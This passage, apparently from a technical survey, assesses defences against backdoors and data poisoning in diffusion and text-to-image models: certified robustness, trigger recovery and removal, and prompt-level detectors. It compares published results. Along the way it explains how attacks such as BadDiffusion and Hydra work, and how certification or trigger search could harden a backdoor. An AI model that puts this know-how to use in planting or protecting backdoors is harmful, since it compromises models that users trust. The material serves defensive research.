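| ImageNette | RAB | 52.26% | 13.26% | 0% | 48.68% |
| ImageNette | Cert-SSB | 77.00% | 34.52% | 5.76% | 49.00% |

The last column suggests that the backdoors mostly worked. MNIST's test set contains 980 zeros and 1135 ones, so zeros make up 46.34% of these two digits. If the test used only these digits, RAB's score equals that of a classifier that labels every triggered picture "0", the attacker's target.

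This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the attack was probably outside the certified radius. The trigger had a length of 0.1, apparently in each poisoned picture, so a radius of 1.5 covers at most 225 poisoned pictures. Qiao and colleagues poisoned 10% of MNIST, which is over 1200 pictures even if they trained on only two digits. DIFF2's trigger has an estimated length of 1.1, so its combined length would be about 13 across the 150 pictures in its smallest CIFAR-10 poisoning test.

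Cert-SSB's certificates are also doubtful as proofs. When every picture gets the same noise level, the formula in its theorem gives a radius $\sqrt n$ times RAB's, where $n$ is the number of training pictures. But RAB proves that its own radius is the largest possible. The published Cert-SSB radii are similar in size to RAB's, so the program evidently computes a smaller radius than the theorem gives.

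Cert-SSB's guarantee has another gap because the method chooses its noise levels using data that may be poisoned. Clean data might lead to different levels, which the theorem does not account for. Sun, Mao and Vechev dealt with a similar problem for test images by also certifying the choice of noise level.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assume a limit on how many training examples the attacker can change, rather than on how much each can change. They use a fixed rule to assign each example to one of many separate parts, train one classifier on each part, and take a majority vote.

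Adding or removing an example affects only one part of the training data, so at worst it moves one vote from the leading label to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If 150 of 250 models vote for "cat" and 60 for "dog", the lead is 90 and the label is safe from up to 44 additions or removals. Altering an example or its label counts as one removal and one addition, and a large patch counts the same as a faint one.

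Levine and Feizi certified the labels of at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, about 0.02% of its training set. BadDiffusion needed to poison 5% to 10% of its training set, although it also altered the loss. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers test pictures that contain a trigger, provided the trigger would fail against models trained without poison.

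*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction takes at least $n$ training examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and tasks that need a lot of data are inherently easier to poison.

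### Denoising the training set

An attacker can add poisoned pictures that look normal and have correct labels to a training set, so that the trained classifier mislabels one particular test picture. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add noise to the whole training set, remove it with a published diffusion model, and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and take a majority vote of the classifiers. This gives a certified radius, as in denoised smoothing, but here the radius limits the combined change to the training set.

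The study trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise. When the user fine-tuned an existing classifier without the defence, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded every time. Denoising at $\sigma$ = 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 4%, while accuracy only fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. For classifiers trained from scratch, the defence reduced attack success rates to between 2% and 16%.

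The certificate covers much weaker attacks than these measurements suggest. Hong and colleagues highlight a radius of 0.1. If that is spread evenly over 500 poisoned pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10, each picture can change by a length of 0.0045, which is about one brightness level in a single colour value. The experiments also provide little evidence about triggers, because the two backdoor attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time even without the defence.

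As before, the proof works with any denoiser that stays the same whether or not the training set is poisoned. If the denoiser was trained on the suspect pictures, poisoning them would also change the denoiser, and the theorem would no longer apply. The defender therefore needs a diffusion model that was not trained on those pictures. If an attacker has tampered with that model, the theorem still holds, but the model could add a trigger to the training pictures. The certificate would not reveal this, because it compares a clean and a poisoned training set that have both passed through the same denoiser.

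Hong and colleagues also suggest recovering some accuracy by first training for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned pictures. This breaks the guarantee, contrary to their claim, because the classifier then trains on the poison without the added noise. Their other suggestion, starting from weights trained on unrelated data, avoids the problem.

### What would change for an image generator?

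One obstacle is the amount of computing required. Rombach and colleagues estimate that training a powerful pixel-based model takes at least 150 processor-days, so 1000 training runs would take at least 150,000, or about 410 years on one processor. Voting needs less training, because each model uses only part of the data, but dividing CIFAR-10 among 250 denoisers would leave each with 200 pictures. The denoisers would probably memorise them, and generation would take 250 times as much computing. Certifying only the fine-tuning of a trusted model would take less computing.

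*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training without added noise or voting. But it uses mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. These generally become very hard to solve as they grow, and representing a denoiser's training run would take an enormous one.

The lack of a natural vote over images is a problem in principle, but it may be solvable. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting to language models, which generate text by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of one) from a list of about 50,000. Separately trained models can vote on each token. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to produce a particular harmful token or phrase,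 which takes more changes than just altering the text. They certified calls to software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%.

Denoisers almost never return identical estimates, so a defender could take the median for each value instead of a vote, though this appears to be untested. If fewer than half of the denoisers were poisoned, the median would lie between the lowest and highest estimates from the clean ones. This would limit the damage at one step, but differences could still build up over the full sampling process, and clean denoisers trained on little data might disagree widely.

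The other obstacle, which more computing cannot remove, is that these certificates assume an honest training program. Counting changes to the data misses most of an attack like BadDiffusion, and a user who downloads finished weights has no training run to certify. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) assumes that users download a trained ControlNet, an add-on network that guides a diffusion model with an extra input image. The backdoor leaves the main diffusion model unchanged. A user could get a training certificate only by obtaining the data and training a new ControlNet instead of using the download.

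### Cert-LAS and smoothing over weights

A certificate over weights starts from the finished model. Qi and colleagues use Cert-LAS to certify a watermark, which is a slight bias in the model's pictures that lets the owner show that someone has copied the model. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its pictures for "a photo of a cat" look like cats to people, but a private classifier rates them as slightly more dog than cat. The classifier is a frozen copy of the original model. It adds noise to a picture, predicts that noise once with a cat prompt and once with a dog prompt, and chooses the prompt that gives the smaller error.

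During training, the program adds random noise to the weights so that the watermark does not depend on their exact values. Layers that consistently change more during fine-tuning get more noise. To check a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains its weights, makes many noisy copies, generates pictures with each, and measures the share that the classifier labels as dogs. That share was about 12.5% for an unmarked reference model and 100% for the watermarked one. A share above 42.6% counts as proof of copying.

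The certificate uses the same argument as randomized smoothing, with weights in place of pixels. Suppose that in a share $P$ of the noisy copies, at least a fraction $s$ of the pictures carry the watermark. After a weight change of size $R$, measured in units of the added noise, the average fraction is still at least

$$s\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P)-R\right)$$

With $s$ = 1 and $P$ = 0.9, this stays above 42.6% for changes up to 1.47. Qi and colleagues combine many values of $s$ to get a tighter bound. Stronger noise lowered image quality slightly, and beyond a point it also reduced the certified radius:

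| Relative noise level | FID | Successful ownership checks | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no watermark | 25.23 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 25.91 | 100% | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 26.54 | 93.8% | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 26.96 | 84.7% | 1.43 |

Embedding the watermark took 2.2 hours on four A100 GPUs. With the same noise in every layer, the radius was only 0.81 at the lowest noise level and zero at the highest.

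The certificate covers only very small changes to the weights. The noise has an average standard deviation of 0.01, so a radius of 1.48 corresponds to a total length of roughly 0.015 over about 860 million weights. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the first fine-tuning step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves almost every weight by about 0.00001. That step has a total length of about 0.29, which is 20 times the certified limit.

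The evidence that the watermark survives ordinary fine-tuning is therefore experimental. After 2000 steps on each of four image collections, Qi and colleagues still detected it at least 99.1% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. They also detected it 96.5% of the time, by the same measure, after a weight change chosen to remove it. That change had length 0.8, well beyond the certified range, and the stricter ownership check then succeeded only about 67% of the time.

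### Does proven persistence make a backdoor harder to remove?

Cert-LAS's watermark has no trigger. An ordinary prompt produces it, and only the private classifier can read it, so the proof does not directly apply to a dormant backdoor. However, an attacker could use the same training to protect a backdoor, because the theorem requires only a yes-or-no test of each picture, such as whether the target appears when the trigger is present.

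Such a proof would show that very small weight changes cannot remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning, which makes much larger changes, or replacing the weights could still remove it. The guarantee also applies to an average over noisy copies of the weights, whereas users run the weights without added noise. When Qi and colleagues checked their watermark without adding noise, a targeted change of length 0.2 made it undetectable.

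Their measurements on SleeperMark, an uncertified watermark, are more informative because a secret word in the prompt activates it, as with a backdoor. After 2000 steps of fine-tuning on the four collections, they still detected it 98.4% to 99.5% of the time. WatermarkDM, an older triggered watermark, had disappeared from all four models. Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean pictures therefore may not remove a backdoor.

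A targeted weight change of length 0.6 cut SleeperMark's detection rate to 6%, and one of length 0.8 removed it. Changes in a random direction had to be about 30 times larger before detection noticeably declined. Finding the targeted changes required the decoder that reads SleeperMark's hidden message. A user who suspects an unknown backdoor has neither the trigger nor the target to guide such a search.

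## How well do defences that look for the trigger work?

Defences that search for a trigger in the seed noise have detected nearly every backdoored model in their developers' own tests, and have usually removed the backdoor with little loss of image quality. Other researchers have had less success with some of these defences, and triggers in prompts are harder to detect. Unlike adversarial training and certificates, these methods are designed for models that someone may have tampered with.

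### Recovering a trigger from the noise estimate

At step 1000, a BadDiffusion denoiser counts only about half of the trigger as noise, whereas a clean denoiser counts nearly all of any pattern. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, search for a pattern $\tau$ that gets this half-sized response. They minimise

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\right\|$$

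where $T$ is the noisiest step and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Averaging over many draws of $\epsilon$ cancels the ordinary noise and leaves the response to the pattern. For a trigger pixel of value 1, the average estimate of a BadDiffusion model rises by about 0.5, so the pixel adds almost nothing to the loss. A clean model's estimate rises by about 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5. (A pattern of zeros also gives a loss of zero, so the result can depend on where the search starts.)

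Elijah then adds the recovered pattern to fresh seed noise and generates a batch of images. If the images are nearly identical and free of noise, the model probably has a backdoor. A small classifier, trained on clean models and on models backdoored by a different attack, makes the final decision. On a collection of 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, its accuracy was 98% to 100% for every attack.

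To remove the backdoor, An and colleagues fine-tune the denoiser to return the same estimate for $\epsilon+\tau$ as a frozen copy returns for $\epsilon$. Training for invariance did a lot of damage in Briglia and colleagues' work, but it is probably harmless here because it applies to one pattern at one step. Two other loss terms preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, using either 10% of the real training data or images the model generated. The attack success rate fell to zero or almost zero for every kind of model, and FID rose by 3% on average.

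After 20 updates without the ordinary training loss, the attacker's trigger no longer worked, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Disabling a known trigger is therefore easier than removing the backdoor. In a test with a stop sign as the trigger, fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack's success rate close to 100%, while Elijah brought it to zero within five epochs.

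Mo and colleagues avoid having to guess $\lambda$. Their method, TERD, puts the same candidate pattern $r$ into two noisy images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, made with different noise, and minimises

$$\left\|\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_1,t)-\epsilon_1\bigr]-\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_2,t)-\epsilon_2\bigr]\right\|-\lambda\|r\|$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small weight that rewards patterns with a larger norm, which keeps the search from ending at zero. The denoiser adds the same multiple of the trigger to both estimates, so these terms cancel, whatever the multiple is. The defender doesn't know the target picture either, so TERD begins at steps 990 to 1000, where the target has almost no weight, and uses random noise in its place. It then generates a rough target from the recovered pattern in ten sampling steps and repeats the search with that target.

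The recovered patterns match the true triggers only roughly, but that can be enough to reject triggered seed noise. For BadDiffusion, their average distance from the true triggers was 20.7, compared with 32.9 for Elijah. The illustrative patch used earlier has a length of only 24. TERD checks whether the noise is more likely under a Gaussian centred on zero or one centred on the recovered pattern, which for BadDiffusion means checking which centre is closer. Triggered noise is on average closer to the recovered pattern whenever the recovery error is smaller than the trigger's length.

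TERD also decides whether a model has a backdoor by measuring how far the recovered pattern is from zero. It correctly classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, as well as every batch of seed noise tested. With no misses in 120 backdoored models, the true miss rate for the same kinds of attack could still be as high as about 2.5%.

PureDiffusion, the method in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extends Elijah's search from one step to the first 50. For BadDiffusion, it replaces the fixed 0.5 with the coefficient $c_t$ derived earlier, which is about 0.50 at all of these steps, so any gain must come mainly from the additional steps. The paper reports near-perfect detection, including for complex triggers that Elijah and TERD detected poorly. An attacker can use the same search to find a stronger trigger for their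 own backdoor, which the paper says cuts training time by a factor of up to 20.

### Cutting out the channels that respond

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for the trigger using the finished images rather than the noise estimate. It runs the whole sampler and adjusts a candidate trigger pattern until the images become alike. Clean models also have patterns that do this, but the result is usually a plain black picture or random noise, so the search penalises images with too little or too much detail. Without this penalty, detection accuracy dropped from 97–100% to 51–75%.

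Diff-Cleanse then estimates how much each channel, a group of weights that produces one feature map, contributes when the model starts from ordinary noise and when it starts from triggered noise. It deletes the 1% to 2% of channels whose contributions differ most and fine-tunes the rest on generated images. Jiang and colleagues report that this removed the backdoors almost completely and raised FID by 2.8 to 4.1 points. A pruning method that does not use the trigger had to delete 5% to 13% of channels and raised FID by 4.4 to 8.5 points. Merely setting the responsible channels to zero could make the backdoor worse, because the model then sometimes produced the target picture from ordinary noise.

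Jiang and colleagues chose some of the settings using knowledge that a defender would lack. They used the standard sampler for BadDiffusion and DDIM for the other attacks, and a looser similarity threshold when the target was a class of images. They also chose the smallest amount of pruning that worked. A defender would have to try several settings and use the recovered trigger to judge the results.

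Clipping the implied picture at each step, described earlier, needs no search at all, but heavily poisoned BadDiffusion models partly withstood it.

### Results from other researchers

Elijah's detection results vary greatly between papers. The figures below are for CIFAR-10. The two later papers each propose a rival method, and the papers test different models and train the detector on different data.

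| Attack | An and colleagues: accuracy | Mo and colleagues: backdoored models caught | Mo and colleagues: clean models passed | Jiang and colleagues: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, single target picture | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers | 100% | 62% | 3% | 62% |

Mo and colleagues trained the detector on one BadDiffusion trigger and target, which is a hard test of whether it transfers to other attacks. The weakness against VillanDiffusion may have a more fundamental cause. When a backdoor is built for a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the denoiser predicts nearly the whole trigger as noise at step 1000, just as a clean one does. Elijah therefore has no half-sized response to find. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the patterns Elijah recovered from these models produced the target only 9% of the time, compared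 with 83% for the patterns Jiang and colleagues recovered.

The BackdoorDM benchmark, by Lin and colleagues, offers a more neutral comparison. They applied Elijah's removal method to four attacks with the same target picture, a cat. A higher error means the triggered images are further from the target.

| Attack | Error from the target, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 → 0.36 | 18.21 → 18.57 |
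| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 → 0.16 | 13.50 → 15.03 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 → 0.11 | 19.71 → 31.36 |
| Li, Ma and Cheng's faint trigger | 0.095 → 0.095 | 58.19 → 18.93 |

Removal worked well on BadDiffusion but only slightly on TrojDiff, where it also did the most damage. Lin and colleagues ran it for 500 epochs on TrojDiff and 11 on BadDiffusion, which may explain the damage. On the faint trigger, it repaired the ordinary images but left the response to the trigger unchanged, so a user who judged by FID would have been misled. This result is weak evidence, because the attack worked far less well in the benchmark than in its developers' own tests, even before the defence was applied.

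TERD's check on seed noise made no mistakes in the benchmark, but Lin and colleagues report its results only for the three attacks it was designed for. None of these methods is meant for a trigger in an uploaded picture, such as DIFF2's.

### Attackers who know the defence

All three research groups tested their method against attackers who knew about it. An and colleagues' attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the training, but the backdoor failed to form because the removal loss contradicts the backdoor loss. Jiang and colleagues' attacker penalised differences between the model's outputs for clean and triggered noise. Diff-Cleanse still found and removed the backdoor when the penalty was light, and a heavy penalty made the model's ordinary images steadily worse during training.

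Mo and colleagues tested TERD against an attacker who weakened the trigger. TERD began to miss backdoors when the trigger was very faint, for example at a tenth of its normal strength for TrojDiff. But the model then confused triggered and ordinary noise, which made its ordinary images much worse. This is the statistical limit on faint triggers described earlier. The attacker only scaled down an existing pattern, so Truong and Le's optimised faint triggers would be a harder test.

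### Checks on prompts

A text-to-image service has to deal with trigger words, and most defences inspect each prompt as it arrives. They differ in what they measure:

- T2IShield examines the attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the image. A trigger that takes over the whole picture makes the maps for all the words look alike.
- NaviT2I masks words in turn and measures how much the neuron activations change at the first denoising step.
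- UFID makes random changes to the prompt, generates four images and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. It needs no access to the inside of the model.
- BlackMirror, a method from 2026, also works from outside and compares the image with the prompt.

*Backdoor Sentinel* adds a check on how the noise estimate changes during generation. With ordinary prompts, the estimates at neighbouring steps are similar. When a trigger steers the image towards the target, the difference between them jumps at certain steps. The method records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this difference for 500 clean prompts, and flags a prompt if the difference at any step it checks exceeds

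$$\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. This makes the test sensitive early in generation without causing many false alarms later. To run the test, an auditor needs the log of noise estimates but not the model's weights.

The paper compares these checks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, apart from BlackMirror. For T2IShield, the table gives the better of two versions on average.

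| Attack | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | Noise consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth) | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| Average accuracy | 56.5% | 64.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

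VillanDiffusion is the easiest to catch because its target replaces the whole picture. EvilEdit changes one object, and the rest of the prompt works normally. Lin and colleagues plotted attention maps and found that the maps for different words looked alike under VillanDiffusion but remained distinct under EvilEdit, which fits T2IShield's near-chance result against EvilEdit. NaviT2I misses the personalisation attack because that backdoor acts mostly in the middle and later steps of generation.

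Even a detector with 86% accuracy would be awkward to use in a live service. If its error rate were the same for clean and triggered prompts, it would wrongly flag about 140 of every 1000 clean prompts.

The Hydra attack, which plants many backdoors in one model, is even harder to detect. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests on prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, detectors had F1 scores of about 9% to 32%. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed 81% of the triggered prompts would score 32%.

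### Breaking or unlearning a trigger word

A service can also change every prompt slightly to try to break any trigger without having to detect it. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing words with synonyms. Attack success rates fell from 88.7% to 40.0% for a personalisation attack and from 61.1% to 45.0% for EvilEdit, whose trigger was "beautiful dog". For BadT2I, the rate rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. BadT2I's trigger was an invisible character, which synonym replacement would probably leave in place, but that doesn't explain the increase. Other versions of the defence alter individual characters and might work better on such triggers.

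Lin and colleagues also tried T2IShield's repair method, which edits the model so that the trigger means the same as an empty prompt. For attacks that replace one object with another, the attacks' success rate fell to zero, but so did the model's accuracy on clean prompts. Either the repair destroyed the models or something went wrong in the test, so the figures are not evidence that the defence works.

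If the defender knows the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes one such method, SKD-CAG, which trains a copy of the backdoored model. The copy receives a prompt containing the trigger and learns to match the noise estimates and attention maps that the original model produces for the same prompt without the trigger. However, finding the trigger is difficult. A wrong guess can erase an ordinary word, and so can a correct one if the trigger contains a useful word. When *Backdoor Sentinel* used UCE, a general editing method, to erase EvilEdit's trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 46.8% to 0.6%, but FID on clean prompts rose from 36.28 to 112.40.

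Their own repair method needs only one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions of it, which presumably still contain the trigger, and a trusted model generates a normal image for each. The suspect model is then trained on these images for 50 updates, using only the denoising steps where its noise estimates were abnormal. An extra loss term pushes its estimates for the normal images away from its estimates for the backdoored ones.

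Across four attacks, the targeted repair lowered the average success rate from 84.9% to 1.5% and hardly changed FID on clean prompts. UCE lowered the rate to 23.2%, and training at all steps for 50 updates lowered it to 29.7%. In a test on one attack, 200 updates at all steps lowered the rate to 0.3% but produced worse images than the targeted repair. The repair can only address backdoors that the detector has already found, and it requires a trusted model that draws the flagged prompt correctly. A user who has such a model might switch to it instead, unless the suspect model has abilities that the trusted one lacks.

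Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor substitute. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that it weakened Hydra's backdoors but did not erase them at once.

### Comparison with adversarial training and certificates

| Approach | What it assumes | Cost | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a noise trigger | Access to the weights, and a backdoor similar to known ones | TERD: 11 to 24 minutes per CIFAR-10 model; Diff-Cleanse: 40 to 50 minutes, including repair | Finds nearly all backdoors of the kinds tested |
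| Checks on prompts | Usually a set of clean prompts and some access to the model's internal values | From about 7 denoising steps to four full images per prompt | Average accuracy of up to 86%, and much worse against Hydra |
| Adversarial training | A model that nobody has tampered with | About 2.5 times ordinary training with Briglia and colleagues' method | Better tolerance of tested perturbations; effect on noise triggers unmeasured |
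| Certificates from denoised smoothing | A change shorter than the certified radius | About two minutes per CIFAR-10 picture | Proof that a label stays the same, even with a tampered denoiser |

A model may have a backdoor even if a search finds nothing, because the search may be unable to detect that kind of backdoor. A certificate covers every kind of trigger within its radius, but most noise triggers are far larger than that radius.

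Trigger search could supply the trigger's approximate direction, which equivariance training lacks. A defender could then fine-tune the denoiser to count all of the recovered pattern as noise, whereas Elijah trains it to ignore the pattern. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of fine-tuning.

Equivariance training might also cause false positives in TERD. If a clean denoiser were exactly equivariant, any pattern would change both of TERD's noise estimates by the same amount, and its effect would cancel out. The reward for longer patterns would then push the search away from zero, and TERD would wrongly report a backdoor. Real denoisers are only approximately equivariant, so finding the size of this effect would require tests on clean models trained with Briglia and colleagues' loss.
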